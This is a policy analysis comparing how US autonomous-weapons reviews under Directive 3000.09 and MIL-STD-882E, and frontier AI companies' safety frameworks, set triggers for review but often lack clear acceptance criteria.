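# Reviews without acceptance criteria: "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US weapons policy and safeguard standards in frontier AI safety frameworks

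## What is an acceptance criterion, and what can a review do without one?

In a safety review, someone with authority decides whether a dangerous system is safe enough to build or use. Governments and companies run such reviews for aircraft, reactors, medicines and weapons. In one newer kind, senior officials at the US Department of Defense must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In another, companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to check those models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards if they find any. The rules for both are fairly clear about when a review must happen but much less clear about how good the weapon or the safeguards must be to pass.

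The weapons policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current version. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Some of these weapons are exempt from senior approval, mainly operator-supervised defensive systems that engage objects rather than people. For the rest, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Among other requirements, they must verify that the weapon allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not include that phrase.

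The company policies are often called "frontier safety frameworks". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one following a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A typical framework names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon, that call for stronger safeguards. The safeguard standard, which says how good those safeguards must be, is often an adjective such as "sufficient" or "robust". Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks and judged many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has complied.

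### The parts of a review

A review has five parts, which the inspection of a new building's passenger lift can illustrate. The trigger is the fact that makes the review compulsory, in this case the owner's plan to open the lift to the public. The standard might be that the brake must hold a car loaded to 125 percent of its rated weight. The evidence is a log of the load test, and the decision-maker is the inspector. The recorded decision is a signed certificate that gives the date and the load.

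The brake rule is an acceptance criterion, which is a condition stated before the review and specific enough that two competent reviewers with the same evidence would agree whether the lift meets it. A criterion does not need to contain a number; "The car cannot move while its doors are open" works just as well. It does need to be stated before the review, because a reviewer who picks the pass mark after seeing the results can always set it low enough for the lift to pass.

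Safety rules also contain process requirements and goals, which can look like acceptance criteria. "A test plan exists" is a process requirement. Two reviewers would readily agree on whether the plan exists, but that establishes only whether someone wrote it, and a lift with an excellent test plan may still have a bad brake. "Minimize failures" is a goal. It doesn't specify how few failures are acceptable, so reviewers who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the designers did enough.

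The directive's glossary illustrates the difficulty. It defines minimizing the probability and consequences of failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. The clarification is sensible, because a weapon that never fires is safe but useless. But the requirement then depends entirely on what counts as "acceptable".

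### One hazard under Military Standard 882E

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) sets out a much more exact method for ordinary hazards. Engineers know it as Military Standard 882E, and its earlier editions go back to 1969. The directive cites 882E in its rules for designers but does not name it among the points that senior officials verify. Before fielding, however, those officials check system safety against a requirements manual. DeLuca and Vega (2024) pointed out in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that the manual's weapons safety annex refers to 882E.

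Under 882E, engineers rate each hazard twice. Severity has four categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000.
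- Negligible: anything less.

Probability has five levels, plus a sixth for hazards the designers have removed. A matrix assigns a risk level to each pair of ratings.

| Probability level | Example value | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable | from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
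| C, Occasional | from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote | from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable | below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F, Eliminated | hazard removed | none | none | none | none |

In an invented example, a truck carries a missile launcher, and a software fault can swing the launcher round while soldiers are loading it. The blow could kill, so the hazard is Catastrophic however rare it is. Engineers estimate that the launcher will strike someone in 2 of every million loadings, and they expect 1,000 loadings over its life. The probability per launcher is therefore 1 in 500, which is Occasional. The hazard is coded 1C, and its risk is High. In a fleet of 500 launchers, the army should expect about one such accident.

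882E ranks the engineers' options for reducing the risk, from most to least effective: design the hazard out, alter the design to reduce it, add a protective device, add a warning device, or use signs, procedures and training. For hazards this severe, it advises against relying on signs and training alone. Suppose the engineers fit an interlock that cuts power to the turning motor during loading, and that it fails 1 time in 100. The chance of an accident drops to 1 in 50,000 per launcher, which is Remote, and the risk becomes Serious. A second interlock of the same quality, if it fails independently of the first, lowers the chance to 1 in 5 million, which is Improbable, and the risk becomes Medium. The risk can go no lower unless the engineers remove the hazard.

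Each of these steps changes who may accept the risk. Under an engineering instruction from the Department of Defense (2020), the top acquisition official of the military service or of the whole department must accept a High risk. An official at the program executive officer level must accept a Serious risk, and the program manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also concur. The required acceptance and concurrence must come before the program exposes anyone to the hazard. The program must also verify that the interlocks work, log the result in a hazard tracking system, and give the government the supporting documents to keep for the life of the launcher.

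So 882E has all five parts of a review, and most of them are precise, but it is less of a pass mark than it looks.

The numbers in the table are only guidance. They come from a non-mandatory appendix, where they are labeled as examples. The mandatory definitions are verbal. A Remote mishap, for instance, is unlikely but possible in the life of an item. The only figure in the mandatory text is for Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. The Department of Defense prefers representative data where they exist and allows the verbal descriptions where they do not. For very rare events, the data usually do not exist. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the accident rate is below one in a million would take about three million loadings without an accident, so engineers instead analyze how the parts can fail.

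The risk level also depends on the denominator. If the engineers count per loading rather than per launcher, the probability for the launcher without any interlock is already 2 in a million, which is Remote. The risk is then Serious instead of High, although the launcher hasn't changed. 882E permits either count, but the program must document the numerical definitions it uses, so a later reader can at least see the choice. The Remote band is also wide enough that a hazard can become several hundred times less likely without leaving it.

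The more important limit is that no cell of the matrix means "reject". The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the proper authority is willing to accept without more mitigation. 882E therefore provides a criterion for classifying a risk, and the classification determines who must answer for it. Two engineers with the same fault data and the same definitions will both rate the launcher 1C, but an executive decides whether soldiers should work beside it, and may say yes. There is a pass mark only if somebody sets one beforehand, for example in a contract clause under which no Catastrophic hazard may stay above Medium. The launcher with one interlock would fail that clause, and the launcher with two would pass.

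The 2012 edition, 882E, is still current, with a single amendment, Change 1 of September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, listed the edits. Most add language on harm to civilians, and none changes the risk tables. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a departmental council approved. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists no 882F in its document history, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to 882E's High risk level in a safety supplement of May 2026.

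### Paired thresholds

For AI models, the nearest equivalent is a pair of measurements. Stelling and colleagues, using terms from earlier work by Campos and colleagues, define a key risk indicator as a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator as a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a set value of its own.

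The launcher example shows how such values can be derived. Let *p* be the chance of an accident without safeguards, *q* the share of cases in which the safeguards fail, and *T* the highest risk that anyone is prepared to tolerate. The risk that remains after safeguards, called the residual risk, is *p* × *q*. It does not exceed *T* as long as *q* does not exceed *T*/*p*. If *p* is 1 in 500 and *T* is 1 in a million, the safeguards may fail at most once in 2,000 times. A single interlock that fails once in 100 times does not meet that limit, but two independent ones do, because they fail together only once in 10,000 times.

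A company could write a rule of the same form for a model. For example, if a fifth of novices can complete a test version of a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help, then the safeguards must stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts by skilled testers to get that help. (These numbers are also invented.) Two reviewers with the test results would agree on whether the model passes. It is much harder to say why the figure should be 999 and not 990, because an army knows roughly how often soldiers load a launcher, but nobody has a comparable count of people who would try to build a biological weapon. Stelling and colleagues therefore ask companies to justify each pair by modelling how the harm would come about, to leave a safety margin, and to commit to a pause if they cannot reach the control value. A company whose framework has only the "if" half will know when it must act, but the framework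 will give it no standard for deciding when it has done enough.

### What a review can do without a criterion

A review without an acceptance criterion can still force preparation, assign responsibility and expose gaps. A program office that wants to field an autonomous weapon has to complete a legal review, test the weapon and train its operators, and some of that work might never happen if no one were going to ask for it. The directive names the offices whose holders must approve the weapon, so they cannot easily claim later that someone else made the decision. The working group that supports these senior officials includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists, and one of them may notice that no one has tested the weapon against jamming. The officials can refuse approval because of missing preparation or a gap like this one.

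A review without an acceptance criterion cannot give a result that other people can predict or check. A developer cannot work out in advance how much human judgment will be enough, and so cannot design a weapon to meet the requirement. Two panels could study the same weapon and the same evidence, reach opposite decisions, and both comply with the directive. An outsider who hears of an approval learns that the officials were satisfied, but not what would have made them reject the weapon.

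Without an acceptance criterion, it is also hard to see when standards slip. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit risk tolerance sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that a written tolerance gives outsiders a reference point if the company later weakens its standards. Similarly, in weapons reviews, an executive who accepts the launcher at 1C leaves a record that they accepted an estimated 1 in 500 chance of a death, which a successor can dispute. An official who finds the level of human judgment "appropriate" leaves no comparable record unless they also write down what the word meant in that case.

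## What does Directive 3000.09 ask senior reviewers to verify?

Directive 3000.09 lists fourteen points for senior officials to verify, seven before a weapon enters formal development and seven before it is fielded. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" appears in both lists, alongside points that are much easier to check. The rules on which weapons need a review are more exact than either list. The latest published version dates from January 2023, although the White House ordered an update in 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

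### Which weapons need a review

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers manually. For the weapons it covers, the ability to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator triggers a senior review. A weapon meets this criterion even if an operator can watch and override it, or if it also has a mode in which the operator picks the targets.

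A weapon is semi-autonomous only if the military intends it to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. In the glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is one example of such a group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not qualify. So an operator selects the target by sending a drone against the column of tanks on a certain road, but not by sending it to look for any tank of a certain model.

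The glossary excludes categories such as "any armored vehicle" outright, whereas Just Security only infers from the examples that they might be too broad. Just Security also describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether drones that then hunt for the individual tanks are still engaging the group that an operator selected.

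Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode intended for autonomous use;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on deployment;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack.

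The last three exemptions apply only to weapons used against materiel (equipment, not people). Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, is probably the best-known weapon of the defensive kind. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) recounts that Kathleen Hicks, who signed the 2023 directive as Deputy Secretary of Defense, named Phalanx among the autonomous systems that US forces had used for decades.

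A flow chart in the directive turns these rules into four yes-or-no questions. One is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The other three correspond to the remaining exemptions. If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process; otherwise, it goes to senior review. If the review does not result in approval, the chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system." The risk matrix in Military Standard 882E has no such outcome. But the chart does not specify what a weapon must achieve to be approved.

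For most weapons, two lawyers with the same documents would probably get the same answer from the chart. The exceptions come from a few words in the definitions, such as "intended". Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A weapon like this may be semi-autonomous only because of its settings and its users' orders. The directive has some protection against abuse of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Acquisition guidance must require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders must get approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that would require it.

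Another such word is "substantially". A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Developers may retrain an AI-enabled weapon's software many times, and the directive does not specify how large a change in behavior requires another review. The definition of operator supervision also has an open term, since the operator must be able to stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".

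### Who approves, and when

Three officials must all approve a system before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. The system needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary. The Deputy Secretary can waive either review because of an urgent military need.

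For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision point that follows the early work on technology and risk. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Officials at this stage therefore have a design, some early results and plans, but no finished weapon. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, and the definition expressly includes prototypes, so even an experimental weapon needs the second approval before a program can send it to a war.

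The working group that supports the officials includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists, along with members from the policy, acquisition and research offices and several parts of the Joint Staff. A military service can ask the group whether a weapon needs a review and what problems the review is likely to raise. The group only advises; the three officials decide. The directive's section on reviews does not require the officials to record their reasons.

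### The fourteen points

The two lists overlap, so the table groups them by subject. The last column classifies each subject by how a reviewer could test it.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding | How a reviewer could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Preliminary review is complete | Review is complete | Yes or no |
| Time and area of engagement | Design keeps to limits, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate point | Against limits the program sets |
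| Human judgment | Design allows "appropriate levels" | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and doctrine allow "appropriate levels" and lawful, careful use | No stated test |
| Risk to non-targets | Design and concept of use account for it | No separate point | No stated test |
| Failures | Design minimizes their probability and consequences | Protections are in place to minimize them, with monitoring for changes | Monitoring: yes or no. The rest: no stated test |
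| Testing | Plans are in place to test to a "sufficient standard" | Tests assess the weapon in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it with "sufficient rapidity" | Existence of plans and tests: yes or no. The rest: no stated test |
| Training and doctrine | No separate point | Both are adequate, available, periodically reviewed and in use | Existence and use: yes or no. Adequacy: no stated test |
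| Operator's controls | No separate point | Controls are readily understandable, with clear feedback and on-off procedures | Existence of procedures: yes or no. Clarity: no stated test |
| AI ethical principles | Plans are in place to ensure consistency | Use will be consistent | Existence of plans: yes or no. Consistency: no stated test |

The yes-or-no points are mostly process requirements. The legal review is the clearest example, because officials verify that lawyers have completed it, but not that they found the weapon lawful. Other clauses require legal reviews to address consistency with the law of war and other applicable law, and allow the military services to consider only lawful weapons for support.

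The point on time and area is the closest that either list comes to an acceptance criterion. If a program specifies that its weapon must finish every engagement within 30 minutes and inside a certain area, testers can check whether it does. But the directive sets no maximum for either limit and requires only that they be consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A program that allowed its weapon twelve hours and a whole province could also satisfy this point.

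This point also appears only in the list for formal development, when the officials can examine just the design. But the directive's general policy requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that the finished weapon stays within its limits, so the test results should cover this point. The officials would see those results under the broader point on testing.

The directive's other requirements often give a direction without an amount. The "sufficient standard" of testing must be consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a large missile needs more testing than a small one, but reviewers decide how much more. The requirement to minimize failures has the same gap, because the glossary explains it as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The glossary's definition of an unintended engagement includes "unacceptable levels of collateral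 damage", so together the two definitions require designers to reduce unacceptable damage to an acceptable level. However, the second definition also refers to the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, which are standards from outside the review.

The point on AI ethics refers to the department's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The directive's text for "responsible" requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", so a reviewer who looks there for help with the first point on the list, human judgment, will find nearly the same phrase.

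### One munition, two reviewers

An invented example can show how much two reviewers could settle with the same evidence. A company offers the army a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Before launch, the commander sets an area of up to 5 by 5 kilometers, a time limit of up to 30 minutes and one target type, a particular model of rocket-launcher truck. The munition finds these trucks with a camera and attacks them without further human approval. An operator can call off an attack while the radio link works. If the enemy jams the link, the munition can still search and attack until its time runs out, and then it disarms itself.

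Both reviewers agree that the munition needs a review. It is autonomous because it targets a model of truck, which is a type of target and not a specific target group. No exemption applies, because the munition attacks instead of defending and its force is lethal. At the review before formal development, both agree that the design includes limits on time and area and that the lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

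The munition returns for approval before fielding with these results:

- In 300 test attacks, it never struck outside its area or after its time limit.
- In 6 of the 300, it dived at the wrong kind of vehicle.
- In 20 exercises with a working radio link, civilian trucks drove into the area after launch, and the crews called off the attack in 17.
- After the testers put new camouflage on the target trucks, engineers needed nine days to retrain the software and check it.
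- The lawyers have finished their review, and every operator has passed a five-day course.

The reviewers can quickly confirm the legal review and the existence of training. They will probably also agree on whether the system meets the time and area limits, although they could disagree about how much confidence to require. If a system commits no violations in 300 attacks, reviewers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its true violation rate is below about 1 percent.

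The level of human judgment is harder to verify. One reviewer thinks it is appropriate because the commander chose the place, the period and the kind of target on the basis of recent reconnaissance. The directive doesn't require an operator to approve each attack, and according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. The other reviewer thinks the level is too low because nobody can respond to a change on the ground for up to half an hour when the enemy jams the link, and the crews missed the civilian trucks in 3 of 20 exercises even when the link worked. Both reviewers accept the results but disagree about how much judgment is enough, and the directive gives them no way to settle it.

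The 6 wrong vehicles raise a similar problem. The observed error rate is 2 percent, though with only 300 attacks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.3 percent. At the observed rate, an army that fired 1,000 of these munitions should expect to attack about 20 wrong vehicles. One reviewer compares the munition with an artillery barrage and finds the rate acceptable. The other compares it with a missile whose operator confirms every target and finds it unacceptable. If the department had set a maximum observed rate beforehand, both would have to reject the munition at a maximum of 1 percent or accept it on this point at a maximum of 5 percent.

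They could also disagree about whether nine days is "sufficient rapidity". That may be quick enough if the enemy repaints its trucks every season, but much too slow if it repaints them every week.

The company could avoid these arguments by changing the intended use. Suppose it removes the option to search for a type of truck, and the army plans to launch the munition only at particular groups of launchers that scouts have found. The munition may then be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even though its camera, warhead and error rate haven't changed. If the launchers tend to drive off before it arrives, the reviewers face the same problem as with the scattered tanks.

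### Where the missing numbers were supposed to come from

Directive 3000.09 calls for numbers and testable requirements but delegates the work of producing them. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing, which is done while the weapon is still being built. The under secretary also oversees "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that are not AI. The under secretary and the Chief Digital and AI Officer must together work out concrete, testable requirements for the AI ethical principles.

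The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office assesses whether weapons work under realistic conditions, oversees the standards for that later testing. The office also evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards. The Chief Digital and AI Officer issues guidance on how to test AI and how to write requirements that testers can check.

These assignments partly address the complaint that the directive has no standards, but the clause on minimum thresholds is ambiguous. It is part of a sentence about research priorities, so it could mean that the under secretary must ensure that thresholds exist, or only that work on them belongs on the research agenda. The clauses also have no deadlines. The lists of points for senior officials to verify do not refer to the thresholds, so the officials could approve a weapon without mentioning them.

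The most formal result so far is the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems that cites Directive 3000.09 as part of its authority. It requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that they do not share with developers and that includes conditions absent from the training data. Testers must also define criteria for whether a test is adequate, such as how closely the test data match the environment in which the weapon will operate.

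The manual lists things to evaluate about people and machines working together, including how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, how much work the system can handle, and whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior in time to prevent a bad outcome. A tester following this list might well run the exercises with the civilian trucks and count how often the crews intervened. The manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. So testers can measure several things that human judgment depends on, and the department has told them to do so.

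The manual sets no pass mark for any of these. Testers who follow it could get the result of 17 out of 20 but would not learn whether 17 is enough. Each program's own requirements set the performance its AI model must reach. Test plans must also satisfy Directive 3000.09 where it applies, so testers looking for the missing standard are referred back to the document that assigned it. The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, which the department plans to add when the test procedures mature.

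The Department of Defense then published two guidebooks for developmental testers, both advisory rather than binding. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) covers AI-enabled systems in general. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined", and that measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are not yet comprehensive or mature. It has chapters on human performance standards, quantified risk and methods for measuring such teams.

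The September guidebook illustrates the problem with a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers can't forbid the arm from touching objects, because it has to grasp the tool, and a list of objects to avoid will miss any unexpected object that enters the workspace. They may then remove the detailed requirements as untestable and keep only a very general one, which gives the designer too little guidance. An autonomous weapon on a battlefield will meet far more unexpected objects than a robot arm at a bench, so it is not surprising that the thresholds are slow to appear.

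According to the guidebook, programs demonstrate a rigorous systems engineering process to the senior review panels, and the review helps ensure that the development process is complete. On this account, the review mainly checks whether the program did the right work. That is valuable, but a program can do all of that work and still produce the munition that the two reviewers disagreed about.

*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's research and engineering office, similarly describes the methods and tools for assessing these systems as "still emerging". The department may have set minimum thresholds in documents it has not released. Of its published guidance, the operational test manual comes closest to a test of human judgment, but it lists what to measure without giving the values required.

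### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. That version had the same basic design, with three senior officials and two approvals, but shorter lists of five points before formal development and six before fielding. It had three exemptions instead of four, and no flow chart or working group. The 2023 version was the first major update, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original.

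Most of the additions make the lists more specific. Before formal development, officials must now consider the geographic area of an engagement as well as its timing, the risk to non-targets, and plans for following the AI ethical principles. Before fielding, they must look for a monitoring regime and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon. The first list's item on human judgment now refers to the "envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". This makes it clearer that reviewers should consider decisions people make before launch, but not how much weight to give those decisions.

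However, the 2023 text drops a 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not start selecting its own targets if it loses communications. Two engineers could readily agree on whether a design met that condition. Much of its effect probably survives, because a weapon meant to select its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and so loses its exemption. But the new rule depends on what the military intends, whereas the old one was a requirement for the design.

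The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon functioned as anticipated. The 2023 revision instead requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. The newer wording is more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat, but someone must also specify how much confidence is sufficient.

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision had made the process much easier to follow. Commanders and project managers could now clearly understand the steps and "what criteria they're going to have to satisfy", he told Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), however, concluded that the new directive did not radically alter the old policy and kept many of its weaknesses.

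Klare is right about the procedure. A project manager can use the flow chart to check whether a weapon needs a review, knows which office should receive the request, and can ask the working group for advice beforehand. Klare is partly right about the criteria, since the lists now cover more subjects in more detail. But "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "sufficient standard" both come from the 2012 text, and the revision defined neither. The project manager therefore knows more about what the officials will discuss but little more about what would satisfy them.

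### What is known about actual reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, DefenseScoop later reported. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. CSIS called the review "incredibly rigorous" while the department was preparing its revision. That may be true of the written procedure, but CSIS had no completed review to base it on.

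The absence of cases has several possible explanations. The services may have proposed only exempt weapons, program managers may have avoided designs that would need approval from three senior officials, or the technology may not have been ready. The public record does not show which of these mattered most, so we can't tell whether the review deterred bad weapons, deterred good ones or made no difference.

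The Defense Department had been willing to announce that there had been no reviews, but it became much less forthcoming in 2023, once there might be some. In August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the process under the new directive had started, but that the details were "not unclassified". In September, a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

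In March, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) noted that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. In July, Just Security found no reports that US forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct denial from the department. Outsiders therefore have no published approval or refusal from which to infer what level of human judgment the officials consider appropriate.

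Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to report to its defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committees must also receive notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, and a law for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers. These rules should let some members of Congress learn how many weapons the officials have approved. As the research service describes them, the rules do not require the department to explain why a weapon's level of human judgment was appropriate or to report the weapons it turned down.

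## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" mean?

The US government explained the phrase in an August 2018 white paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service quotes the central passage, which describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term" and says there is no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level can differ between weapons, domains of warfare, types of warfare and operational contexts, and between functions in a single weapon.

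A ship's gun that shoots down missiles has only seconds to respond and usually has no civilians in front of it, so its crew may reasonably switch it to automatic and watch. A drone that looks for vehicles near a town has more time and can go wrong in more ways. How the drone steers around a tree doesn't need much human judgment, but its choice of target needs more.

The research service adds that human judgment over the use of force means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. This involvement includes a person's decision that the use will be careful and lawful. On this reading, a commander could exercise all the necessary judgment before launch.

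Under the white paper's explanation, the loitering munition that two reviewers disagreed about need not fail just because no person approves each attack. The explanation does not settle whether half an hour without radio contact is too long near a road with civilian traffic, because the appropriate level depends on context, and the reviewers disagree about the context.

A reviewer could turn "how, when, where and why" into four yes-or-no questions and check that a person had answered each one. The munition would pass, even if the commander had relied on scouting reports from the previous week. A reviewer can easily verify that somebody made a decision, but the quality of the decision depends on how much the commander knew and how long that knowledge stayed true. The explanation sets no minimum for either.

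A standard can vary between weapons and still be fixed for each one. The directive's lists of points to verify do not require a program to state, before the officials meet, what level of human judgment its weapon needs where the army expects to use it. If they did, the level could remain flexible in the white paper's sense and still give reviewers an acceptance criterion.

### Why the directive does not require a "human in the loop"

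The directive has categories for weapons without a person "in the loop", although many people believe that US policy requires one for every attack. The Congressional Research Service matches the popular terms to the directive's categories. A person is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one, and "out of the loop" of any other autonomous weapon.

The directive permits all three groups and requires appropriate levels of human judgment for each, although many weapons in the last two also need senior approval. The human judgment requirement cannot mean that an operator must select every target, because no autonomous weapon could then comply.

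In the popular terms, the loitering munition's operator is "on the loop" while the radio link works and "out of the loop" once the enemy jams it, so the weapon changes category in flight.

"In the loop" would be easier to test than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Engineers could check whether the munition can attack a truck that no operator selected. But a weapon could pass that test even if its operator used very little judgment. Suppose an operator sees 80 targets an hour on a screen and approves each with a click. A person has then selected every target, after an average of 45 seconds' thought. The ship's gun would fail the test whenever missiles arrived too fast for the crew to approve each shot, even if nobody but the crew was nearby.

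### What the critics object to

Human Rights Watch objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 directive makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who will determine it. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change", but the revision did not explain what level is appropriate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as lacking a clear definition.

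The second complaint is only partly right. Senior officials decide for weapons that go to senior review. They are "ultimately making the call on these systems", Michael Horowitz of the Pentagon told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. However, the requirement for human judgment also covers weapons that never reach senior review, including semi-autonomous missiles and drones. The military services must design those weapons to allow appropriate levels of judgment, and the weapons go through the ordinary acquisition process for approval. Commanders then make their own decisions in the field. Several people may therefore decide what is appropriate for the same weapon at different times, with no common measure.

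Human Rights Watch also criticizes the 2023 revision for deleting several references to "control", a word the United States has repeatedly objected to in international meetings. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the word had raised questions about "what exactly 'control' means" and how it differs from judgment. That concern is reasonable, but a critic could also ask what exactly "judgment" means.

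The deletion that Human Rights Watch quotes probably matters less than it seems. The 2012 text referred to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which is about hijacking, not how closely an operator supervises an attack. The 2023 directive still requires designers and testers to deal with interference by unauthorized parties.

### Would another phrase give reviewers a test?

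The best-known alternative is "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want states to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, and to require it for the use of all other autonomous weapons. They also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. They prefer "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm.

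The difference matters for the loitering munition. A reviewer who looks for control must ask whether anyone can intervene, and nobody can once the enemy jams the link. But the reviewer must also decide whether limits on area and time set before launch count as control, and whether that control is "meaningful", a word as open to interpretation as "appropriate".

Supporters of the phrase have tried to make it more specific. The two organizations' 2020 treaty proposals divide it into conditions on the decision-maker, the technology and the operation. For example, the decision-maker should understand the situation and have time to deliberate, a person should be able to intervene after activation, and the weapon should operate within limits on time and area. Many of these conditions resemble the directive's own points on time, area, training and operators' controls. The proposals would give a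 reviewer a good list of things to examine, but "time to deliberate" could mean ten seconds or ten minutes.

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is much closer to an acceptance criterion. Two reviewers could probably agree, from the munition's design and training data, that it targets trucks, not soldiers. The ban would still need a rule for trucks with drivers in them. The directive already makes a similar distinction in three of its exemptions, which apply only to weapons used against materiel.

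The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance, so the munition might satisfy the policy even without a radio link. The phrase makes the dependence on context explicit, as the American white paper does. "Involvement" is weaker than "control", and arguably weaker than "judgment", since a person can be involved in an attack without deciding anything important.

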